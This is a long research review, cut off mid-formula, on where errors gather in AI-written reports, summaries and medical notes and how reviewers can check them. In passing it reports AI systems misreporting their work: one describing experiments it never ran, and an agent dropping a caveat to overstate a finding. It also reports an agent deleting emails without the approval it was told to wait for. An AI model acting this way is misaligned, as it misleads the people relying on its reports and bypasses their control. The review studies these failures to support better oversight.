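A report also summarizes the work behind it. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), Peng, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the errors in an agent's analysis reach its report. The benchmark has 97 simulated industrial projects in which the result of one analysis determines whether the next is valid. For example, if a gauge gives unreliable readings, the agent can't draw valid conclusions about the parts it measured and should stop or change course.

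Thirteen models took the right route at 92% of the points where the data permitted the next analysis, but at only 19% of the matching points where the data ruled it out. The automatic scorer counted an error whenever a model ran an analysis that the data ruled out, even if the report didn't use the result. So Peng and colleagues had three certified quality-improvement experts read a sample of the reports without knowing which model had written them.

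In 32 of the sampled runs, the agent took a wrong route where it should have stopped or changed course. In 17 of these, the report stated a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted, so an error made during a run does not always reach the report. From the whole sample, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports rely on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where an agent should have stopped or changed course, with an interval from 31% to 61%.

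The experts also read 20 reports from points where the data did permit the next analysis, and found that 6 of them claimed too much. A reviewer who has confirmed that an analysis was valid still has to read the agent's interpretation of the results.

The experts judged each report as a whole, so these figures cover the summary and body together. Peng and colleagues later traced individual results through the reports with an AI model's help, in a single pass they call exploratory. Of 30 results from work past the decision point, 25 reappeared in another section of the report. One agent calculated a capability index, which measures how well a process stays within its specification limits, and warned that the process was too unstable to treat as a single process. In the project summary, the agent left out the warning and presented the index as a finding about long-term performance. Another agent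 repeated a similar index in a later section, but included the index's limitations and declined to draw a conclusion about the current process.

If reviewers give this check to another AI model, the result may depend heavily on which model they choose. Peng and colleagues had three AI models answer the experts' questions about the same reports. The models' estimates of the share of reports that relied on invalid evidence ranged from 30% to 72%, while the experts' estimate was 45% before weighting.

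### Density and consequence

No study seems to have compared errors per claim in the summaries and body text of the same AI-generated documents, so it is unproven that summaries contain more.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), by Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, comes closest to comparing error rates between sections. They gave coding agents a short overview of a published paper, along with its figures, tables, references and any available code, and asked them to write the full paper. A language model then extracted the claims from each section, including the abstract, and checked them for contradictions with the original. But the main measure is the total number of contradictions per paper, which averaged more than 10 for Claude Code and about 3 for Codex. Counting errors and claims separately for each section would allow the comparison.

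Miyai and colleagues give scores by section for how fully and accurately the agents covered the original's main points. The abstract scored highest for every agent tested, at 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. This is only weak evidence against the idea that summaries are the worst part, because the agents started from an overview that already contained most of what an abstract needs.

Other evidence suggests that some serious errors gather in the body. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers in which an AI system reported experiments it had never run, despite explicit instructions not to. These inventions often appeared in ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) and other secondary analyses rather than in the main results. Abstracts often omit these analyses, so a reviewer who read only the abstract would often miss the inventions.

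Summaries seem prone to overstatement. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly journal articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. He studied only journal articles, and a stronger claim is not always false. Still, it makes sense to compare a summary's wording with the document's most cautious passage on the same point.

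The better argument for checking summaries is that more people read them. Most recipients of a long report probably read only the summary, though figures are hard to find. Suppose all 100 recipients of the 200-claim report read the summary and only 20 read on. An error in the summary then reaches five times as many readers as an error in the body. If errors are equally dense in both parts and each check takes the same time, checking a claim in the summary also protects five times as many readers. That advantage would disappear only if the error density in the summary fell to a fifth of that in the body.

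The advantage of checking the summary shrinks if its claims take longer to check, as they will when one claim depends on a dozen others. It can also shrink if the few people who read the body are the ones who act on it. If an engineer takes a load limit from an appendix, an error there matters more than one on a first page that 80 people skimmed.

Some readers who see only the summary are AI systems. Thelwall worries that a language model without access to the full articles will take the confidence of their abstracts at face value and pass it on to users. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers revised the presentation of more than 500 preprints, including the abstracts and discussions, but not the methods or results. AI reviewers gave the revised versions higher scores. It isn't clear how far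 human readers would do the same.

Software can do part of the checking. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system that stores every value its experiments produce in a register that the writing agent can read but not change. A program then compares each number in the draft with the register. If a number in the abstract, results or experiments has no match, the system rejects the whole document. Elsewhere, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder. This check catches invented figures, but it would have passed the 12% in the cycle-lane report if the register held that value. A person would still have to notice that injuries "fell" in the body but the lanes "cut" them in the summary.

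## Exceptions: lost qualifications and flagged cases

Advice to check the exceptions in a document can refer to conditions or limits on general statements, such as "except in pregnancy" or "in mice only". It can also refer to cases that an automatic system flags for a person, while everything else goes through without review. Language models often drop conditions when they summarise, and a reviewer can't find a dropped condition by reading only the summary. Flagging works well in some factories and laboratories, but only for failures that set off a flag.

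### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models state a study's conclusions more broadly than the study does. They collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. Two coders marked a text as generalised if its conclusions described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense or recommended an action.

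In one of the originals, weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for the same group, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% already had generalised conclusions. The share was higher in every set of summaries from the four recent models that received all three prompts:

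| | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the 20% from these shares to get their headline figure, that the first three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude, and nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the models that received the request. The researchers tried only one wording, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, and a request to keep particular conditions might work better. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 instead of 0.7 cut those odds by 76%.

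For the full articles, the researchers also compared the AI summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Odds exaggerate differences between common events. For example, ChatGPT-4o's 65% is 3.25 times the abstracts' 20%, but the odds are 7.4 times as high. Journal Watch authors write for other experts, so a university press office might have generalised more often than they did.

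These figures do not count dropped conditions directly. DeepSeek's summary of a bariatric surgery study kept the restriction to adults with obesity and the comparison with patients who had no surgery, but it still counted as overgeneralised because "was associated" had become "is associated". A summary that left out a dose but stayed in the past tense might not count. The models are also more than a year old, though there is some sign that the preference for general statements persists. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred statements about whole categories for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly did not.

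### Conditions and negations in newer models

*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models keep a condition when they condense a text. In 1,364 of its cases, a text of about 2,500 tokens contains a chain of facts about invented people and places, one of which holds only under a stated condition. The models were given worked examples and instructed to condense the text for a given question while keeping necessary qualifiers. Gemma-4-31B kept the condition in 85% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 84% and GPT-5.4-mini in 50%.

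The condensed versions were only about 100 tokens long, much shorter than most summaries, and the strongest models preserved more when they had more room. None of the three is a flagship model either. But better models may make the remaining losses harder to notice, because their flawed versions more often lack only one fact. Man and colleagues looked at 991 cases in which all four sizes of Gemma-4 had lost something. The smallest model lost exactly one required fact in 16% of them, and the largest did in 61%.

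Lost qualifications are more of a problem with longer material. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a user's conditions when an AI system summarises a long session to free up space. In one experiment, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

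In the larger test, the shortened sessions kept an average of 17% of such conditions. Two methods that only cut or filtered the text kept none, which lowered the average, but GPT-5.4-mini's results also ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. These summaries are meant to let the work continue, so they can easily lose a condition on how to do it. Summaries for human readers have a different purpose and may keep more of these conditions.

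A condition can also remain in the text with the wrong meaning. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) lists weakening, reversal and errors of scope alongside omission. *RuleWeaver* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules, describes a model that picked out the right facts about unpaid fees but reversed an "unless" and reached the opposite legal result. *LexFlip* (2026) points out that replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") in a French legal text turns a duty into a discretion. An automatic check that measures word overlap will barely register the change.

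Nested exceptions take the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law for certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. A prompt that warned about the problem cut wrongful rejections from 7 to 4 but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. By April, the model's error rate with the original prompt had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. The researchers sell a rule engine that competes with language models, so their choice of test deserves some suspicion, but they did report the improvement.

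The results are better on ordinary contracts. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026), ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each of 10 contracts covered each of 58 scenarios, and they were mostly right. They were less stable on complex scenarios, and when a contract had no relevant clause, they often treated that as a denial of cover. The results are weaker on long summaries of legal cases, where *Gavel* (2026) found too little detail at a median rate of 76.5% and too much at 26.5%.

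In *SciTrek* (2025), no model correctly answered more than 19% of 132 negation questions about long scientific articles, but most of those questions were also difficult in other ways, so the effect of negation is hard to isolate. The results in *SciZoom* (2026) are more encouraging. Two annotators compared 223 AI-written statements of papers' contributions with the papers and found 91.7% fully supported, 8.3% partially supported and none unsupported. A statement that had lost a condition would probably be counted as partially supported.

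So newer models can keep most conditions when the source is short and the instructions ask for them. It is unknown how often the best current models drop a condition from an ordinary long report.

### Starting from the source

Suppose a company has a twenty-page travel policy. Page 3 allows staff to work from abroad for 30 days a year, except during probation. Page 14 excludes countries where the company has no insurance. An AI summary reads, "Staff may work from abroad for up to 30 days a year, except during probation."

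A reviewer who checks the exception in the summary will find it on page 3 and approve the sentence, because nothing in the summary points to page 14. Keeping one exception may even make the sentence look careful.

The general statement is wrong because it is too broad, but the exception beside it is correct. A reviewer who has only the output should therefore be more suspicious of broad, unqualified statements than of the exceptions they can see.

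If the source is available, the reviewer should first list the conditions in it that would change what a reader does, then look for each one in the output. Searching the source for "unless", "except", "only", "provided that" and "subject to" is a quick way to begin, but it will miss conditions without such markers, such as a statement that all of a trial's participants were men. If the source is too long to read, the reviewer can search just the passages that support the statements people will act on.

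Software can work in the same order. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital summaries, goes through the patient's record and estimates whether each sentence belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. Other AI checkers check only what the output contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such checker, whose developers used it on clinical notes and told the model not to flag missing information.

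Listing the conditions before the model writes the summary also helps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a separate step that extracted the user's conditions and appended them to the summary, which raised the share of conditions kept to over 90%. A person commissioning a report could write such a list by hand, give it to the model as conditions that must appear, and keep it for the review.

### Review by exception in factories and laboratories

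Drug manufacturers have to document every step in making a batch. Under review by exception, software screens the record and a person looks only at the entries it flags. PharmTech's *Review by Exception* gives the industry definition, under which human review is necessary only when a value is out of specification or shows some other discrepancy. Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz reason in *Case Study 7 Manufacturing Execution Systems Electronic Batch Records* that no special review is needed if the process and materials stay within their specifications. According to ISA's *Digital Transformation of Batch Review*, serious exceptions can require several signatures.

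In a customer presentation published by the software supplier OSIsoft, Sanofi Genzyme reported that its system had reviewed over 24,000 of about 28,000 batch records without manual review, saving more than 11,000 hours. The presentation excerpt gives no figure for faults the system missed.

Many medical laboratories release test results automatically unless a rule holds a result for a person to review. The simplest rule sets an upper and a lower limit. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of setting those limits: the reference range, the same range widened by the allowable measurement error, and the 2nd and 98th percentiles of results. Other rules hold a result if it differs too much from the patient's previous one or if the sample shows signs of interference.

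Laboratories test these rules before relying on them. One hospital, in *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, first ran the rules on historical records and chose abnormal cases to see whether the system would hold them. It then ran the system alongside its staff, who still checked and released every result themselves. The Croatian *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* require laboratories to test every rule and to release no patient results through the system during the test. The vendor glossary *Batch Review by Exception (BRBE)*, from SG Systems Global, recommends a similar parallel run for batch records.

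*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* has the most useful figures, from a trial of automatic release for thyroid tests. Of 5,913 results, 4,540 (76.8%) passed the rules. Two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of those and found none that the system should have held. That is good evidence, although it can't rule out a few mistakes among the other 4,389. The pass rate stayed close to 75% over three months of normal use.

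A high pass rate saves work but does not show that the rules are safe, because wider limits let more results through, right or wrong. Twenty laboratories in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* raised their pass rates by 19% to 51% after revising their rules and ranges. To judge safety, a laboratory also has to check some of the results that passed.

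Flags on a long document have to point to individual claims, or one held claim will hold the whole document. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, 71.1% of individual tests passed auto-verification but only 21% of tubes did, presumably because one held test holds the whole tube.

### When an AI system flags its own errors

These systems work when a failure changes something that a rule measures. A contaminated sample may give an impossible potassium value, which a rule will hold for review. If someone swaps the samples of two healthy patients, both sets of results may be normal and pass. Similarly, the sentence "Staff may work from abroad for up to 30 days a year" contains nothing out of range, so a rule could detect a missing qualification only by comparing the sentence with the policy.

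Some AI tools try to do without a source by flagging statements about which the model seems uncertain. One method asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a fraction *p<sub>k</sub>* of the answers falls in group *k*, the disagreement, known as semantic entropy, is

−Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*.

Ten answers that split evenly between two meanings score 0.69, while ten with the same meaning score 0 and are not flagged, even if all ten are wrong.

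Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that this happens often. They tested four models on seven sets of questions, usually with ten answers to each. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all the answers fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous general questions to 99% on financial summaries. Simpson and colleagues saw the same consistency with nested exceptions. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven cases it had failed, and it was wrong all 70 times.

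The 99% may be partly due to how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped them by overall similarity, so two long summaries with different figures could count as having the same meaning. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy did no better than chance on the financial summaries. A measure that kept small differences between answers did better, and would rank a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one about 75% of the time.

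The probability the model assigned to each word it wrote can also reveal some errors on which the answers agree. But in 21% to 56% of those cases, depending on the questions, the model was less uncertain than it typically was when right. With GPT-5.4, even the best method for each set of questions ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one only 67% to 81% of the time. That is useful for deciding what to check first, but far too weak to justify leaving the rest unread. None of the 13 methods used doubts the model expressed in words, such as "this figure may be out of date", and those need to be tested separately.

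A flag is more dependable when it comes from comparing the output with something outside it, such as AutoResearchClaw's register of experimental values. A program could similarly collect the source sentences that contain "unless" or "except" and flag any whose condition is missing from the output.

An organisation could test such a program much as the laboratories test their rules. It would first remove known conditions from correct summaries and count how many removals the program flags. It would then run the program for a few weeks while reviewers still compare every summary with its source. The lost conditions that reviewers catch and the program misses would show which kinds still need human review.

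## Other places where errors gather: late passages, checkable details and omissions

Several studies of long AI-generated texts report more errors towards the end. Auditors of AI-written medical notes found many errors in particular details, such as allergies and patients' names. Omissions need separate treatment because they have no position in the text.

### Late passages

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They asked for long summaries, up to 30% of the source's length, then cut each summary into five equal parts and split every part into single facts. Another model scored each fact from 0 to 1 by how well the best-matching part of the source supported it.

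| Model and length of source | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | Rough enrichment of last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 7,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 1.3 |

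Llama's scores fell towards the end at every source length, and those of Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini mostly did too. At four of the eight source lengths, though, Mistral's last fifth scored higher than the average of its first four fifths. All four models are small and about two years old.

The last column is calculated using the gap between each score and 1 as the error density, on the assumption that each fifth has the same number of claims. Even for Llama with the longest source, the result is only about 1.3. If the 200-claim report followed that pattern, the last 40 claims would contain about 2 of its 8 errors, compared with 1.6 in 40 random claims. The scores are also not true error rates. When GPT-4 compared whole sentences with the source, it rated Llama's summaries of 8,000-token documents 86.8% faithful, although the five scores in the table average only 0.70.

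Human-written news summaries dipped in the middle on the same measure but recovered by the end, so the decline does not seem to come from summarising itself. Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary gets longer, most of the models give more weight to their own earlier sentences and less to the source. Mistral did this much less, which fits the explanation, but one exception among four models is weak evidence.

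The decline towards the end also depends on how the text is produced. With 7,000-token sources, the last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 10.3 points below the average of the rest. Having the model summarise the source in pieces and then merge the results reduced the gap to 2.0 points. Another method, meant to keep the model closer to the source, widened it to 15.8. A report that an agent drafts section by section may therefore show no decline towards its end.

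Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, saw a similar pattern in five models, including the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the models two to ten documents and asked for bullet points on one topic. Accuracy rose over the first three bullets, because the models tended to open with broad introductory remarks, and then fell in later bullets.

But a bullet counted as hallucinated if it matched none of the expected points, even if it was true. When Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets themselves, most of the faults were generic statements or failures to follow the instructions. In the news summaries, invented content made up less than 9% of any model's faults. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two bullets giving a general lesson, so part of the late decline may be due to padding. Keeping only the first five bullets improved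 the overall score by at most 2.5 points.

Late errors can also be a sign that the model has run out of material. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to describe 500 photographs. Objects not in the picture usually turned up late in the description. The researchers then cropped each picture to about a third of its area or, in a separate test, supplied two sentences of description and asked for other details. Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier. They suggest that a model first describes what it recognises and then guesses to complete the description. If written reports work the same way, the sections to check are those with the thinnest sources, wherever they appear in the report.

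There are no comparable measurements for reports by current models. The nearest are for fiction, in *Lost in Stories*, which covers GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all about a year old. It gives an average position for each of seven kinds of contradiction. Two fall 40–60% of the way through a story and the other five come earlier, although the paper's text places most contradictions in that range. The researchers always treated the earlier passage as the fact and the later one as the error, which by itself makes errors appear later in the story. If both passages fell at random, the later one would be 67% of the way through on average. For six of the seven kinds it was between 34% and 49%, so these stories don't support the idea that errors pile up at the end. The number of errors also grew roughly in proportion to length, as it would if their density stayed the same.

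Some of these patterns may come from the checker. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports that small models checking financial documents were best at finding errors in the final third and worst in the middle third. Suppose a document has ten errors in each third, and a checker finds five at the beginning, three in the middle and six at the end. The final third appears to hold 43% of the errors, an enrichment of 1.3, although every third has the same number. This bias should affect Yang and colleagues' results less, because their method scores each fact separately. It could easily affect the fiction results, which depend on an AI checker that found 550 of 1,000 planted contradictions. Two professional novelists who read the same stories found 171, so a map based on human reading would have missed even more errors.

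The text after an error deserves a closer look. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), researchers took three models' answers to questions on obscure subjects and replaced the first error in each answer. The models then made half as many errors in the rest of the answer, even when the replacement was also false. The later errors apparently depended on the model's particular original mistake, much as the wrong snooker match shaped the rest of that research run.

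### Wrong details in medical notes

The most detailed recent evidence on where errors occur comes from ambient scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for a clinician to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient, and obtained 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British ones with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American ones, and 40 were written by the researchers.

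Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for one known kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then compared each of these with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes (31.3%).

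| Kind of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the clinician specified |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The recording of the name is inaudible, and the note has a chemotherapy brand name instead |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, and the note has only the advice that followed |
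| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call has findings from a physical examination |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note records an ECG that the patient still has to book |

These six groups contain 61% of the findings. Several searches could find the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

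Many of the failures occurred because medical notes usually include details such as a name, a date or an examination, and the scribe filled the gap when the consultation did not supply one. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note described the rash under physical examination. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

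A reviewer can look for this kind of error by checking whether the source provided the details the document had to contain. In a business report, those might be the date of a decision, the name of the person responsible or the size of a survey. An invented date looks like any other date, so the reviewer is unlikely to notice it by reading the sentence alone.

The test conditions probably produced some of these errors. The scribes had no patient records, which in many clinics would supply the name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure to 24.8%.

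These results are not enough to calculate an enrichment for any kind of detail, because nobody counted the correct statements in the notes about allergies, dates or examinations. There could be many medication errors simply because the notes contain many statements about medication. Even so, Fox and colleagues recommend that clinicians check five things before signing: allergies and medication, whether an examination took place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis they gave aloud, and plans that the note records as completed. This advice is sensible because each check is short and a mistake could change the patient's treatment.

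Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings without knowing which ones the AI models had accepted. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and the other, who had no part in it, upheld all 12 she saw. They also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be real failures. Either the AI reviewers were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error, and the study doesn't show which. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, though they used none of its commercial products in the measurements and published their prompts and verified findings.

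### The effect of the review instruction

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how the reviewing models decided what to count. To measure this, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a more lenient instruction. They told it to keep a finding if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence stayed the same.

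| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one | Omissions among accepted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of accepted findings from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review accepted everything that the full strict process had accepted, plus 889 more findings. Neither percentage is the true one, because there is no fixed answer to whether an arguable fault counts as an error. Two scribes could therefore be of the same quality even if one is reported to have errors in 28% of its notes and the other in 97%.

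The instruction also changed which kinds of error appeared most often. In the full set, the strict reviewers accepted 32.2% of the possible errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of the possible inventions, but only 6.1% of the possible omissions and 4.5% of the possible cases of a plan recorded as done. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a note should have mentioned something, and a reviewer told to reject doubtful cases will usually reject a possible omission. So errors gather in checkable details partly because the review was strict.

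The strict and lenient reviews differed most on text under the wrong heading. In the re-reviewed sample, the strict process accepted 4.3% of these cases and the lenient review accepted 88.5%. Misplaced text made up 6.7% of all accepted findings under the strict process and 18.0% under the lenient review. An organisation that used the lenient results to direct its reviewers would have them spend far more time checking for misplaced text.

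The strict results suit a reviewer with little time because they leave out most quibbles, but they can also leave out serious errors that are hard to prove. Plans recorded as done had the lowest acceptance rate of any kind of error. Yet of the 46 findings in the two groups that fit this description, 44 were rated as errors that could plausibly change treatment or endanger the patient. In one of them, a note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

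### Omissions

The natural way to measure omissions is as the share of the source's important facts that the document leaves out, since omissions are not among the document's claims. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they refer to different texts.

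Many audits instead report omissions as a share of all errors. In the studies Fox and colleagues compare, the share was 54% for one commercial scribe and 83% for another, 76.3% across five platforms, and 86.3% for notes written by ChatGPT-4. In their own study, it was 23.1%.

Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how auditors find and judge errors, not to scribes that omit less. The strict instruction explains little of the gap. With the lenient instruction, the same model's share of omissions rose only from 22.3% to 28.2%, a change that could be due to chance. Switching to the other reviewing model raised the share more, but only to 33.9%. Before any review, omissions made up only 31.1% of the possible errors that the searches found in the 115 notes, which was already a lower share than in any of the other audits.

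The share of errors that are omissions falls when auditors find more errors of other kinds. An auditor who finds 20 omissions and 5 other errors would report that omissions make up 80% of errors, while one who finds the same 20 omissions and 65 other errors would report 24%. Most of the searches in the scribe study targeted other kinds of error, which would lower the share of omissions in this way.

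Auditors also disagree about what counts as missing. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note records it in the history but not in the allergy list, a doctor who looks only at the list would miss it, and some auditors would call that an omission. Fox and colleagues' reviewers took a different view. In a sample of 40 possible omissions that they had rejected, they had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

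Results also differ between products, as the same auditors used the same method to get the shares of 54% and 83%. But studies that use the same unit can get similar results. In one pilot, doctors assessing their own AI-drafted notes found an accidental omission in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues found at least one in 15.4%.

Current AI checkers are poor at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the scribe study, tested how well AI models could tell flawed notes from clean ones by comparing them with transcripts. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed notes had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

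Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better. Doing the listing and checking in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that did both caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. It also caught 58.9% of the most serious omissions, leaving about two in five for a person to find. Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

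A human reviewer has to start from the source too, as with dropped conditions, and should set aside time for this apart from checking claims.

### Using one map for another model or document

In the scribe study, products that did the same job made different errors. One scribe produced all 53 of the missing diagnoses, in both of its note formats, but none of the 44 invented dates. A clinic that learned where to look with one product and then switched to another could end up looking for errors the new product rarely makes.

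Broader kinds of failure did sometimes recur across products. Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into eleven loose families, such as timing errors and invented demographics. Nine of these appeared in notes by two or more products on the same consultation, but this happened in only 45 of the 330 cases where a family appeared in a consultation. The share of notes with a verified failure also varied with the type of consultation, from 13.5% to 43.4% across the four sets. Fox and colleagues cite a hospital trust's evaluation which found that accuracy varied with the clinical work rather than with the product.

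Models also differ in the errors they make when they carry out tasks in several steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested six models on the same 42 industrial questions. In one model, 18 of the 27 runs with a hallucination had an error of scope, while in another only 2 of 22 did. Human annotators marked the most hallucinations at the third task in a run, and fewer at each of the last few tasks. This is the opposite of errors gathering late, although the counts may fall partly because fewer runs had that many tasks.

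Research reports have different weak points. In *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking such reports, 27.0% of the claims that nobody had deliberately altered were unsupported. Some had no identifiable source or cited the wrong paper. Others attributed one experiment's result to another, or extended a local finding to places where it hadn't been tested. A reviewer could still use the general lesson from the scribes, that models fill gaps with plausible details, but a list of fields in a medical note would be little help.

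The evidence so far doesn't identify a fixed position where reviewers can expect errors to gather across models and types of document. AlgeriaTech's advice to keep a log of errors makes more sense than relying on position, provided the log covers one type of document and records the model and how the document was produced. Reviewers also need to apply one written definition of an error consistently, or a change in the log may reflect only a change in how strict they are. The log should include some randomly chosen passages, because otherwise it will show errors mainly where reviewers were already looking.

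## What a clean sample says about the rest of a document

A reviewer who checks a few claims and finds no errors can conclude something about the unchecked claims if they chose the sample at random, though the conclusion is often weaker than people expect. If they chose claims that looked risky, they need further assumptions to conclude anything about the rest.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long had the same problem. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) gave a solution for products that arrive in batches, or lots. An inspector tests a random sample from each lot. The lot passes if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, the inspector tests every remaining piece. The US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship (NIST, the US standards agency, *What is Acceptance Sampling?*).

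The buyer first decides what share of defects they can tolerate. The inspector then picks a sample size that limits the chance of passing a lot with that share. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) call this chance the consumer's risk. They work through an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%. To meet these limits, the inspector can test 75 pieces and allow no defects, or test 170 and allow two. But if the factory's usual output has 0.45% defects, the 75-piece plan fails 28.7% of these good lots, and the inspector must then test every piece in them. On average, the inspector tests 340 pieces per lot under this plan, against 205 with the larger sample. An organisation that reviews many similar reports could also do more checking overall if it orders a full check whenever a small sample contains a single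 error.

Dodge and Romig use acceptance sampling only to decide what to do with a lot, not to estimate its quality, and NIST stresses the same point. Dodge and Romig also leave out how often bad lots arrive, because a producer's performance may change. Their consumer's risk is therefore the chance that a bad lot passes, but someone holding a document that has passed needs to know the chance that it is bad.

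### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a document has *n* claims, *f* of them wrong, and a reviewer checks *b* claims at random. Write C(*n*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. All of these samples are equally likely. A sample misses every error if all its claims come from the *n* − *f* correct ones, and C(*n* − *f*, *b*) samples do. The chance of missing every error is therefore

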